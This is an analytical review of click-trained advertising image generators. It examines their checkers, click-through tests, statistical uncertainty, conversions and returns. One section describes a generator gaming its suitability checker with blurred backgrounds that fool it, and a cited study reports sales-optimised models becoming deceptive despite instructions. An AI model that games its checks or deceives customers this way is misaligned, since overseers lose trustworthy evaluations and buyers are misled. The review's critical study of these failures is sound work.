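ReliableAd had the most usable pictures and the lowest ImageReward score. The first three systems rank in exactly opposite order on the two measures, and the same happened when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. ImageReward would therefore be a poor substitute for a checker here. With 500 products, ReliableAd's lead over Flux-Fill is clear, but its lead over Uni-AdGen could be chance. A usable picture may also be unsuitable, because a lipstick of the right size standing firmly on a running track could pass both criteria.

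The same project's product-background similarity (PBS) measures how alike the backgrounds of two pictures are. General image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors, mostly capture the product in the foreground. PBS uses an encoder trained on 681,123 pairs of pictures that show the same product against different backgrounds, so that it learns to give different backgrounds different vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two pictures' vectors. In a test on 3,000 images, pairs with the same background scored 0.421 higher on average than pairs with different backgrounds. For three general encoders, the gap was below 0.05.

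*Design Your Ad* uses PBS to compare each generated picture with one the user clicked. Uni-AdGen scored 0.634 with full use of the user's click history and 0.617 without it, a difference of 0.017, which is small next to the gap of 0.421. More importantly, PBS measures similarity to a clicked picture, not suitability. If the user clicked on a picture of a lipstick on a running track, another running track scores high and a dressing table scores low.

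PBS could be more useful for detecting a loss of variety. A shop could use it to see whether the backgrounds of different products grow more alike from round to round. The shop would first have to check that PBS works across products, because each training pair showed only one product.

### When the checker becomes the reward

A checker that only filters pictures can be useful even if it makes mistakes, but it lets through a larger share of unsuitable pictures when the generator is worse. For example, a checker might pass 95% of suitable pictures and 10% of unsuitable ones. If 84% of the generator's backgrounds suit their products, as in CAIG before preference training, about 2% of the pictures that pass would be unsuitable. At the 60% match rate that CAIG had after five rounds of DPO alone, nearly 7% would be unsuitable.

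Engineers may want to reduce the number of rejected pictures by training the generator to pass the check. Du and colleagues did this, adding a term to the loss that was meant to preserve the pictures' visual appeal. But this training also rewards pictures that the checker passes by mistake. Suppose the checker detects a running track by its white lines, and the click reward still overrates tracks. The highest total reward then goes to a track with blurred lines, which scores well on predicted clicks and passes the check. If pictures of lipsticks on such tracks grow from 1% to 30% of the output, the pass rate can still rise towards 100%.

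The shop could detect this only with a check that plays no part in training, such as a second checker. This checker should preferably use a different model and different labels, since two similar checkers may both rely on the white lines. The shop should also avoid using the second checker's score to choose among many training runs, because that is also optimisation, though much weaker than training.

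People easily recognise a blurred running track, but they review images slowly. At five seconds an image, reviewing the 320,000 images from CAIG's training would take 444 hours, while reviewing 1,000 finished advertisements would take less than an hour and a half. Human review is therefore more practical just before publication, which is when Chen and colleagues used it. Reviewers who see one image at a time may still miss a faint texture, or fail to notice that every lipstick stands on the same marble washstand. Rejecting images also doesn't change the generator, so reviewers will have to keep rejecting the same faults unless the shop retrains it.

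## What real clicks show and what they leave out

Researchers at JD.com have tested three click-trained image systems on real customers. In each test, their newest method had a CTR 5% to 8% above the baseline, but the baselines differed. Chen and colleagues compared CAIG with its own prompt model from before preference training, and Lu and colleagues did the same with their group-wise system. Zhang and colleagues compared their edited advertisements with the originals. The table also includes Shopee's test of CG4CTR.

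| Test | Size | Baseline | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Over 10 million impressions | CAIG before preference training | DPO alone +5.7%, DPO with PCPO +7.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, separate A/B test | Over 60 million impressions | Advertising without CAIG's images | +2% |
| Lu and colleagues | 10,000 products | Group-wise model before preference training | Group-wise model +5.5%, CAIG +3.4%, CG4CTR −2.1% |
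| Zhang and colleagues | About 20 million impressions | Original advertisements | Their editing system +6.86%, Gemini +5.52%, GPT +3.25%, CAIG +0.20% |
| Yang and colleagues | Five product categories | Sellers' original images | CG4CTR +10.4% |

### Why CAIG gained 7.4%, 3.4% and 0.2%

A gain over the untrained prompt model can almost disappear when the pictures are compared with the seller's own advertisements. Suppose the original lipstick advertisements have a CTR of 1.500%, the untrained model's pictures 1.400% and CAIG's pictures 1.503%. CAIG would then gain 7.4% over the untrained model but only 0.2% over the originals, so the same pictures could produce both published figures.

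For this to happen, the untrained model's pictures would need to attract about 7% fewer clicks than the sellers' advertisements, which is believable. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, reports a test of product titles at Alibaba. Titles from a language model given simple instructions and no further training had a CTR 9.83% below that of human-written ones.

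However, the two tests used different pictures. In its own test, CAIG described a background and Stable Diffusion generated it around a bare product photograph. Zhang and colleagues gave every method's suggestions to Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, an image editor, which applied them to existing advertisements. CAIG was trained to describe backgrounds, not to suggest changes to a finished advertisement. Its 0.20% is therefore weak evidence of how CAIG's own pictures would have done against the originals.

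When Lu and colleagues generated pictures with CAIG, the gain was less than half what Chen and colleagues had reported. Their baseline may have been stronger, because they had also trained it to describe typical users and predict who would click. Without group information, their own system gained 1.4%, less than CAIG. That version uses only the DPO part of CAIG's loss, so the missing PCPO term may explain some of the difference, although the two systems also differ in their reward models and length of training.

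CG4CTR's results vary even more. Its 10.4% gain is over sellers' original images, which often had plain backgrounds, while its 2.1% loss is against a much newer model. Chen and colleagues also list a 3.7% gain under the name CG4CTR, but that result comes from putting only its reward model into CAIG's training loop. If a shop still uses plain product photographs, the 2.1% loss does not mean that CG4CTR would reduce its clicks.

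### Large gains without click training

Gemini's suggestions raised CTR by 5.52% and GPT's by 3.25%, although neither model had been trained on JD.com's clicks. Zhang and colleagues' system was only 1.34 percentage points ahead of Gemini in the same test. If each method received an equal share of the impressions and the CTR was about 1.5%, as in Lu and colleagues' test, that lead has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so it could be due to chance.

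Zhang and colleagues' prompt model has only eight billion parameters, so matching Gemini would still be useful to a shop that wants to run its own model. But most of the gain over the original images may come from a capable image editor and sensible advice rather than from learning what JD.com's customers click. The published examples show cleaner layouts, clearer views of the product and shorter text, which a good designer might have suggested without any click data.

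General-purpose models are no better than chance at picking which of two existing advertisements has the higher click-through rate, yet their edits attract more clicks. Improving a weak advertisement may be easier than ranking two reasonable ones. If so, a model's accuracy on pairs understates how useful it can be as an editor.

### How much could be chance

None of the three JD.com papers gives confidence intervals for its click results. If CAIG's main test divided its 10 million impressions equally among the five versions and the CTR was about 1.5%, each gain has a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.7 points. PCPO's lead over DPO alone is also 1.7 points, so the evidence that PCPO attracts more clicks is much weaker than the evidence that it keeps backgrounds suitable.

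Results for single product categories are even less certain. The next table lists CAIG's gains alongside those of Zhang and colleagues' editing system, which were measured against a different baseline.

| Category | DPO alone | DPO with PCPO | Editing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | +3.7% | +9.5% | +11.4% |
| Fashion | +3.2% | +7.6% | – |
| Home appliances | +6.2% | +7.8% | +14.0% |
| Computers | +4.7% | +5.4% | +11.6% |
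| Digital products | +5.8% | +3.2% | +3.9% |

Digital products were the only category in which DPO alone did better than PCPO. The difference was 2.6 points, and its margin of error is about five points if the category received a tenth of the impressions, which is a generous assumption with 44 categories. The difference may therefore be due to chance. It could also be real, for example if the same few backgrounds suit most cameras and headphones, so that a method that encourages product-specific backgrounds has little to offer. The editing system also gained little in this category, so digital products may just be harder to improve.

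Its gains also varied by page, from 13.3% on the order page and 12.8% on product detail pages to 5.2% in the homepage feed and 4.2% on the shopping cart page. A retailer that shows most of its advertisements in a feed should expect a smaller gain than the overall 6.86%.

Lu and colleagues report gains to three decimal places, such as 5.479%, but these match gains calculated from CTRs rounded to two decimal places, such as 1.46% and 1.54%. Because of rounding alone, their true gain could be anywhere from 4.8% to 6.2%, and CAIG's from 2.7% to 4.1%. They don't report how many impressions the test had. With a million impressions per method, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points, so their two-point lead over CAIG could be due to chance. With ten million, the margin would be about 0.7 points.

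They also report only the overall CTR. The system is meant to serve groups that an average doesn't represent, so the gain for each group would have been more informative.

Chen and colleagues' A/B test is the most useful result for a shop deciding whether to adopt CAIG. It split traffic between a version of the service with CAIG's images and one without. The gain in clicks was only 2%, but with 30 million impressions on each side, the margin of error would be about 0.4 points. The test added CAIG's images to a pool of existing advertisements, which may explain why the gain is smaller than 7.4%.

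In CAIG's main test, a bandit model chose between two pictures per product, so the results partly reflect variety. Suppose one method makes two lipstick pictures with CTRs of 1.4% and 1.6%, and another makes two with 1.5%. Both average 1.5%, but once the bandit has found the 1.6% picture, the first method gets up to 6.7% more clicks. A generator that had learned to put the same washstand behind every product would lose this advantage, so the test penalises one kind of drift.

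Wei Feng, Haohan Wang, Zheng Zhang and Jingjing Lv are co-authors on all three JD.com papers, and the tests share a platform, a customer base and probably much of their software. No team outside JD.com appears to have repeated any of the tests on its own traffic. This doesn't make the results wrong, and a team that tests its own earlier system honestly may well find a smaller gain, as happened with CAIG.

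### What reviewers kept from the customers

Advertising professionals screened the pictures before the CAIG and editing tests, so the click results describe only those that passed.

The match rates show how many pictures this may have removed. After five rounds of training, about 40% of the pictures from DPO alone were unsuitable, compared with 20% under PCPO and 16% before preference training. To get two acceptable pictures per product, a shop would need to generate about 3.4 on average with DPO alone and 2.5 with PCPO. The online figures of +5.7% and +7.4% don't include this extra work. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether they replaced a rejected picture or dropped the product. If they dropped products, the two methods may have been tested on different products.

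Without the check, the results could have changed in either direction. The next table assumes that suitable pictures perform as they did online, and that unsuitable pictures have the same CTR whichever model made them. The left column shows this CTR relative to that of a suitable picture from the untrained model.

| CTR of unsuitable pictures | DPO alone, unscreened | DPO with PCPO, unscreened |
|---|---|---|
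| 10% lower | +1.0% | +5.6% |
| 10% higher | +5.8% | +6.2% |
| 20% higher | +8.0% | +6.6% |

If customers scroll past odd pictures, such as a lipstick on a running track, most of DPO's gain disappears. If those pictures make them curious, DPO alone gets more clicks than PCPO, and a shop that looked only at CTR would choose DPO even though it produces twice as many unsuitable backgrounds. We can't determine from the published clicks which row is closest to the truth.

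Screening also makes PCPO's lead harder to explain. The reviewers had removed the obvious mismatches from both methods' pictures, so fewer mismatches cannot directly account for the extra clicks. If the lead is real, the PCPO pictures that passed must have been more attractive than the other method's, perhaps because suitability comes in degrees and the reviewers only passed or rejected each picture.

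Lu and colleagues mention checking for portraits and other privacy problems before display, but not checking that product and background match. If they didn't check for this, their test is the only one of the three where mismatched pictures could have affected the clicks. This might be another reason CAIG gained less there, though the different baseline explains it equally well.

JD.com could test whether clicks help detect drift by showing a random sample of rejected pictures to a fraction of a percent of its users and comparing the resulting clicks and purchases with those for accepted pictures. The drawback is that a few customers would see a badly matched advertisement.

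### Fresh clicks in place of a reward model

Zhang and colleagues trained their prompt model on preference pairs from real clicks, so it could not exploit a reward model's mistakes. But a single new label from clicks can be less reliable than a predicted one.

The 20 million impressions were used both to build the 68,704 pairs and to evaluate the methods. If every pair had its own two pictures and the evaluation had used no impressions, each picture would have had about 146 impressions, or about two clicks at a CTR of 1.5%. When one picture is really 10% better than the other, a label based on so few clicks picks the better one only about 55% of the time. By comparison, CAIG's reward model agrees with much better-measured CTRs in 58.6% of pairs. Pictures that appear in several pairs would have had more impressions, so the real labels may be somewhat more accurate.

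If the shop divides impressions at random, errors in labels from fresh clicks largely average out over tens of thousands of pairs, whereas a reward model's bias towards running tracks does not.

The Alibaba experiment with product titles shows how much noise can matter. Chen, Ren and colleagues trained a language model with DPO on 50,000 click-labelled pairs, but its titles beat the human-written ones for only 42.1% of products. They then trained separate models on pairs from products with few, some and many page views, and tested all of them on reliable pairs.

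| Page views in the training pairs | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 52.3% |
| 101 to 500 | 54.9% |
| Over 500 | 57.6% |

To get better labels, they collected clicks on a million new titles for 200,000 products. For two weeks, users in 5% of the platform's traffic saw the new titles and the human-written ones with equal probability. A separate group of users saw the same titles under the same conditions. Each training pair consisted of a human-written title and a new one that had beaten it. The pair received full weight if the new title also won in the second group, and half weight otherwise.

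If each group's label is right 55% of the time, a label that both groups agree on is right about 60% of the time. When they disagree, each group is equally likely to be right. The pair then carries no information about which title is better, so a weight of zero would make more sense than a half. Alternatively, the shop could pool the clicks from both groups and calculate a single, more reliable CTR for each title.

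Even so, the weighting seems to have helped. In a further two-week test on a million products not used in training, ordinary DPO raised CTR by 3.48% over human-written titles. Weighting by agreement raised the gain to 3.79%, and giving more weight to pairs with larger CTR differences raised it to 4.76%. After the system went live for all traffic, the gain was 1.11%. Chen, Ren and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it is another reason to be cautious about gains from short tests.

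The better the candidates, the fewer clicks a shop loses while collecting this data. At Alibaba, the new titles' CTR was 0.46% below that of the human-written ones during collection. With a tenth of all traffic in the two groups, two weeks of collection would lose fewer clicks than the later 1.11% gain adds in one day. If the candidates had been as poor as the untrained model's titles, recovering the lost clicks would have taken about twelve days.

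Images take more work because someone has to generate and review each one, and CAIG needs new images in every round. Collecting a week of clicks in each of five rounds would take over a month, while CAIG's five rounds took about 20 hours once the reward model was ready.

A shop could therefore train the generator on the reward model's scores and use a smaller number of fresh clicks to check the reward model. After each round, it would show a few thousand pairs of newly generated pictures at random and measure how often the reward model correctly predicted which picture in a pair got more clicks. If this accuracy fell from 58% to 50% on the new pictures but stayed at 58% on old advertisements, the generator would have moved on to pictures that the reward model can't rank. The sample would have to be large and well measured, because noisy labels push any accuracy towards 50%.

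Fresh clicks cover only pictures that pass screening. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers removed pictures with incompatible backgrounds before customers saw them, so the preference pairs contain few examples of such pictures losing. The shop could add pairs in which the rejected pictures lose. This would need no further reviewing, and the pairs would reflect the reviewers' judgement of suitability, which clicks don't measure.

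### More clicks, but not always more purchases

Purchases per impression equal the CTR multiplied by the conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to a purchase. A 7.4% gain in CTR brings no extra purchases if the conversion rate falls by 6.9%. This could easily happen if the additional visitors clicked only out of curiosity about an odd image, such as a lipstick on a running track.

None of the three JD.com studies reports conversion rates. Zhang and colleagues expect their system to earn an extra 117 million yuan a year at current traffic, but they don't show the calculation, and their published test results cover only clicks. Yang and colleagues did report revenue for CG4CTR.

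| Category | Change in CTR | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All | +10.4% | +9.7% |
| Women's shoes | +7.0% | +9.0% |
| Women's bags | +12.9% | +4.3% |
| Travel | +9.9% | +12.6% |
| Beauty | +11.8% | +7.9% |
| Mobile | +14.2% | +14.5% |

Overall, revenue rose almost as much as clicks. For women's bags, revenue rose only a third as much as clicks. The last five rounds of training raised the CTR gain for bags from 10.7% to 12.9%, but the revenue gain only from 4.2% to 4.3%. We would expect this if the generated images had begun to attract people who weren't interested in buying a bag. It could also be chance, because a few expensive sales can change revenue considerably, and the results have no margins of error.

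Yang and colleagues also don't define revenue. If it means what advertisers pay Shopee, and they pay for each click, revenue will rise with clicks even if nobody buys anything more. The same caution applies to the Alibaba titles, where revenue per thousand impressions rose by 1.02% and CTR by 1.11%.

*Creative4U* (2025) gives better evidence on purchases, though its system selects advertising images rather than generating them. In month-long tests on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, without a further ranking system, its selections raised CTR by 2.4% and the conversion rate by 0.96% compared with a bandit model. If the conversion rate is per click, as is usual, purchases per impression rose by about 3.4%. Images that attract more clicks therefore don't have to bring in customers who are less likely to buy. But a selector can only choose from the images it receives, while a generator can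 keep moving towards stranger ones as it trains.

Tests of recommendation systems, which choose products instead of pictures, have produced conflicting results. In *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025), an online shop compared models trained to predict clicks, cart additions or orders. Each group had about 1.8 million impressions of the recommendation block. The models trained on cart additions and orders raised both orders and the value of goods sold. The click-trained model did not, but it also failed to raise clicks, so the test doesn't show how successful click optimisation affects purchases.

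*Equip Pre-ranking with Target Attention by Residual Quantization* (2025) tested a click-trained model on Taobao. The model raised CTR by 0.57%, but it raised the conversion rate by 4.59% and the value of goods sold by 7.57%. The researchers attribute the larger sales gains to their training data. Taobao's existing system already favours products likely to sell, so a model that learns to tell displayed products from undisplayed ones also learns something about sales. That explanation doesn't apply to CAIG, because its reward model compares two displayed pictures of the same product.

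### When customers click against their own interests

Even a real increase in clicks from interested people can leave them worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of media consumption in which a platform wants to serve its users but can observe only their engagement. What users choose in the moment can conflict with what they actually want. Some changes to the content that raise engagement also make users happier, while others make them less happy.

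A clearer view of the shade might raise the CTR of the shop's lipstick by 5%, but so might a background that hides the shade and makes people curious. The click log would look the same in both cases. Customers who regret their clicks may also take time to react. In the model, engagement can rise steadily until users abruptly quit. A one-week test like those at JD.com would record the rise but end before users quit.

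Group-wise optimisation could make this worse. Lu and colleagues' user data has 20 attributes, including whether a person tends to buy on impulse. A generator given a summary of a group of impulse buyers could learn which pictures trigger impulsive clicks, and its CTR would rise. There is no evidence that their system does this, but its click results could not show whether it does.

The problem remains when sales replace clicks as the measure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales setting, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The experiment used text and simulated buyers, so its percentages don't apply to pictures in a real shop. But it shows how a seller can do better on a measure much closer to its commercial goal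 than clicks while treating customers worse.

Pictures can mislead in similar ways, and the risk depends on what the generator may change. CAIG keeps the product's pixels, so it can't make the lipstick look glossier, but it can make the lipstick look larger by placing it beside a tiny mirror. Zhang and colleagues' system edits the whole advertisement, including the product's presentation and the promotional text. Their reviewers checked visual quality and whether the product and background were compatible. A shop using such a system would also need to check that the product in the picture still looks like the real one and that the text is true.

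### Returns and complaints

Returns would show more directly whether a picture had misled buyers. None of the click-trained image studies reports returns, complaints or customer ratings, and there appears to be no published field test that measures them for such images. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) comes closest, with field experiments in online retail in which generative AI raised the conversion rate without worsening return rates or customer ratings. The study attributes the gains to easier search, information, communication and personalisation, so it is only indirect evidence about images optimised for clicks.

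To see why the omission matters, suppose the shop earns 20 yuan on each lipstick it sells and loses 30 yuan on each one a customer returns. A new picture makes the shade look brighter than it is, and the old and new pictures each get a million impressions.

| | Old picture | New picture |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 15,000 | 16,110 |
| Purchases | 450 | 467 |
| Returns | 45 | 70 |
| Profit in yuan | 7,650 | 7,240 |

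Clicks are up by 7.4% and purchases by 3.8%, but the shop earns 5% less and has more disappointed customers. It would not notice either problem if it tracked nothing after the purchase.

Measuring returns takes far more traffic than measuring clicks. With the old picture's figures, a shop would need about 3,800 purchases, or 8.5 million impressions, per version to reliably detect a rise in the return rate from 10% to 12%. That is too many for one lipstick, but the shop could pool results across thousands of products. At the same purchase rate, CAIG's A/B test, with over 60 million impressions, would have been large enough.
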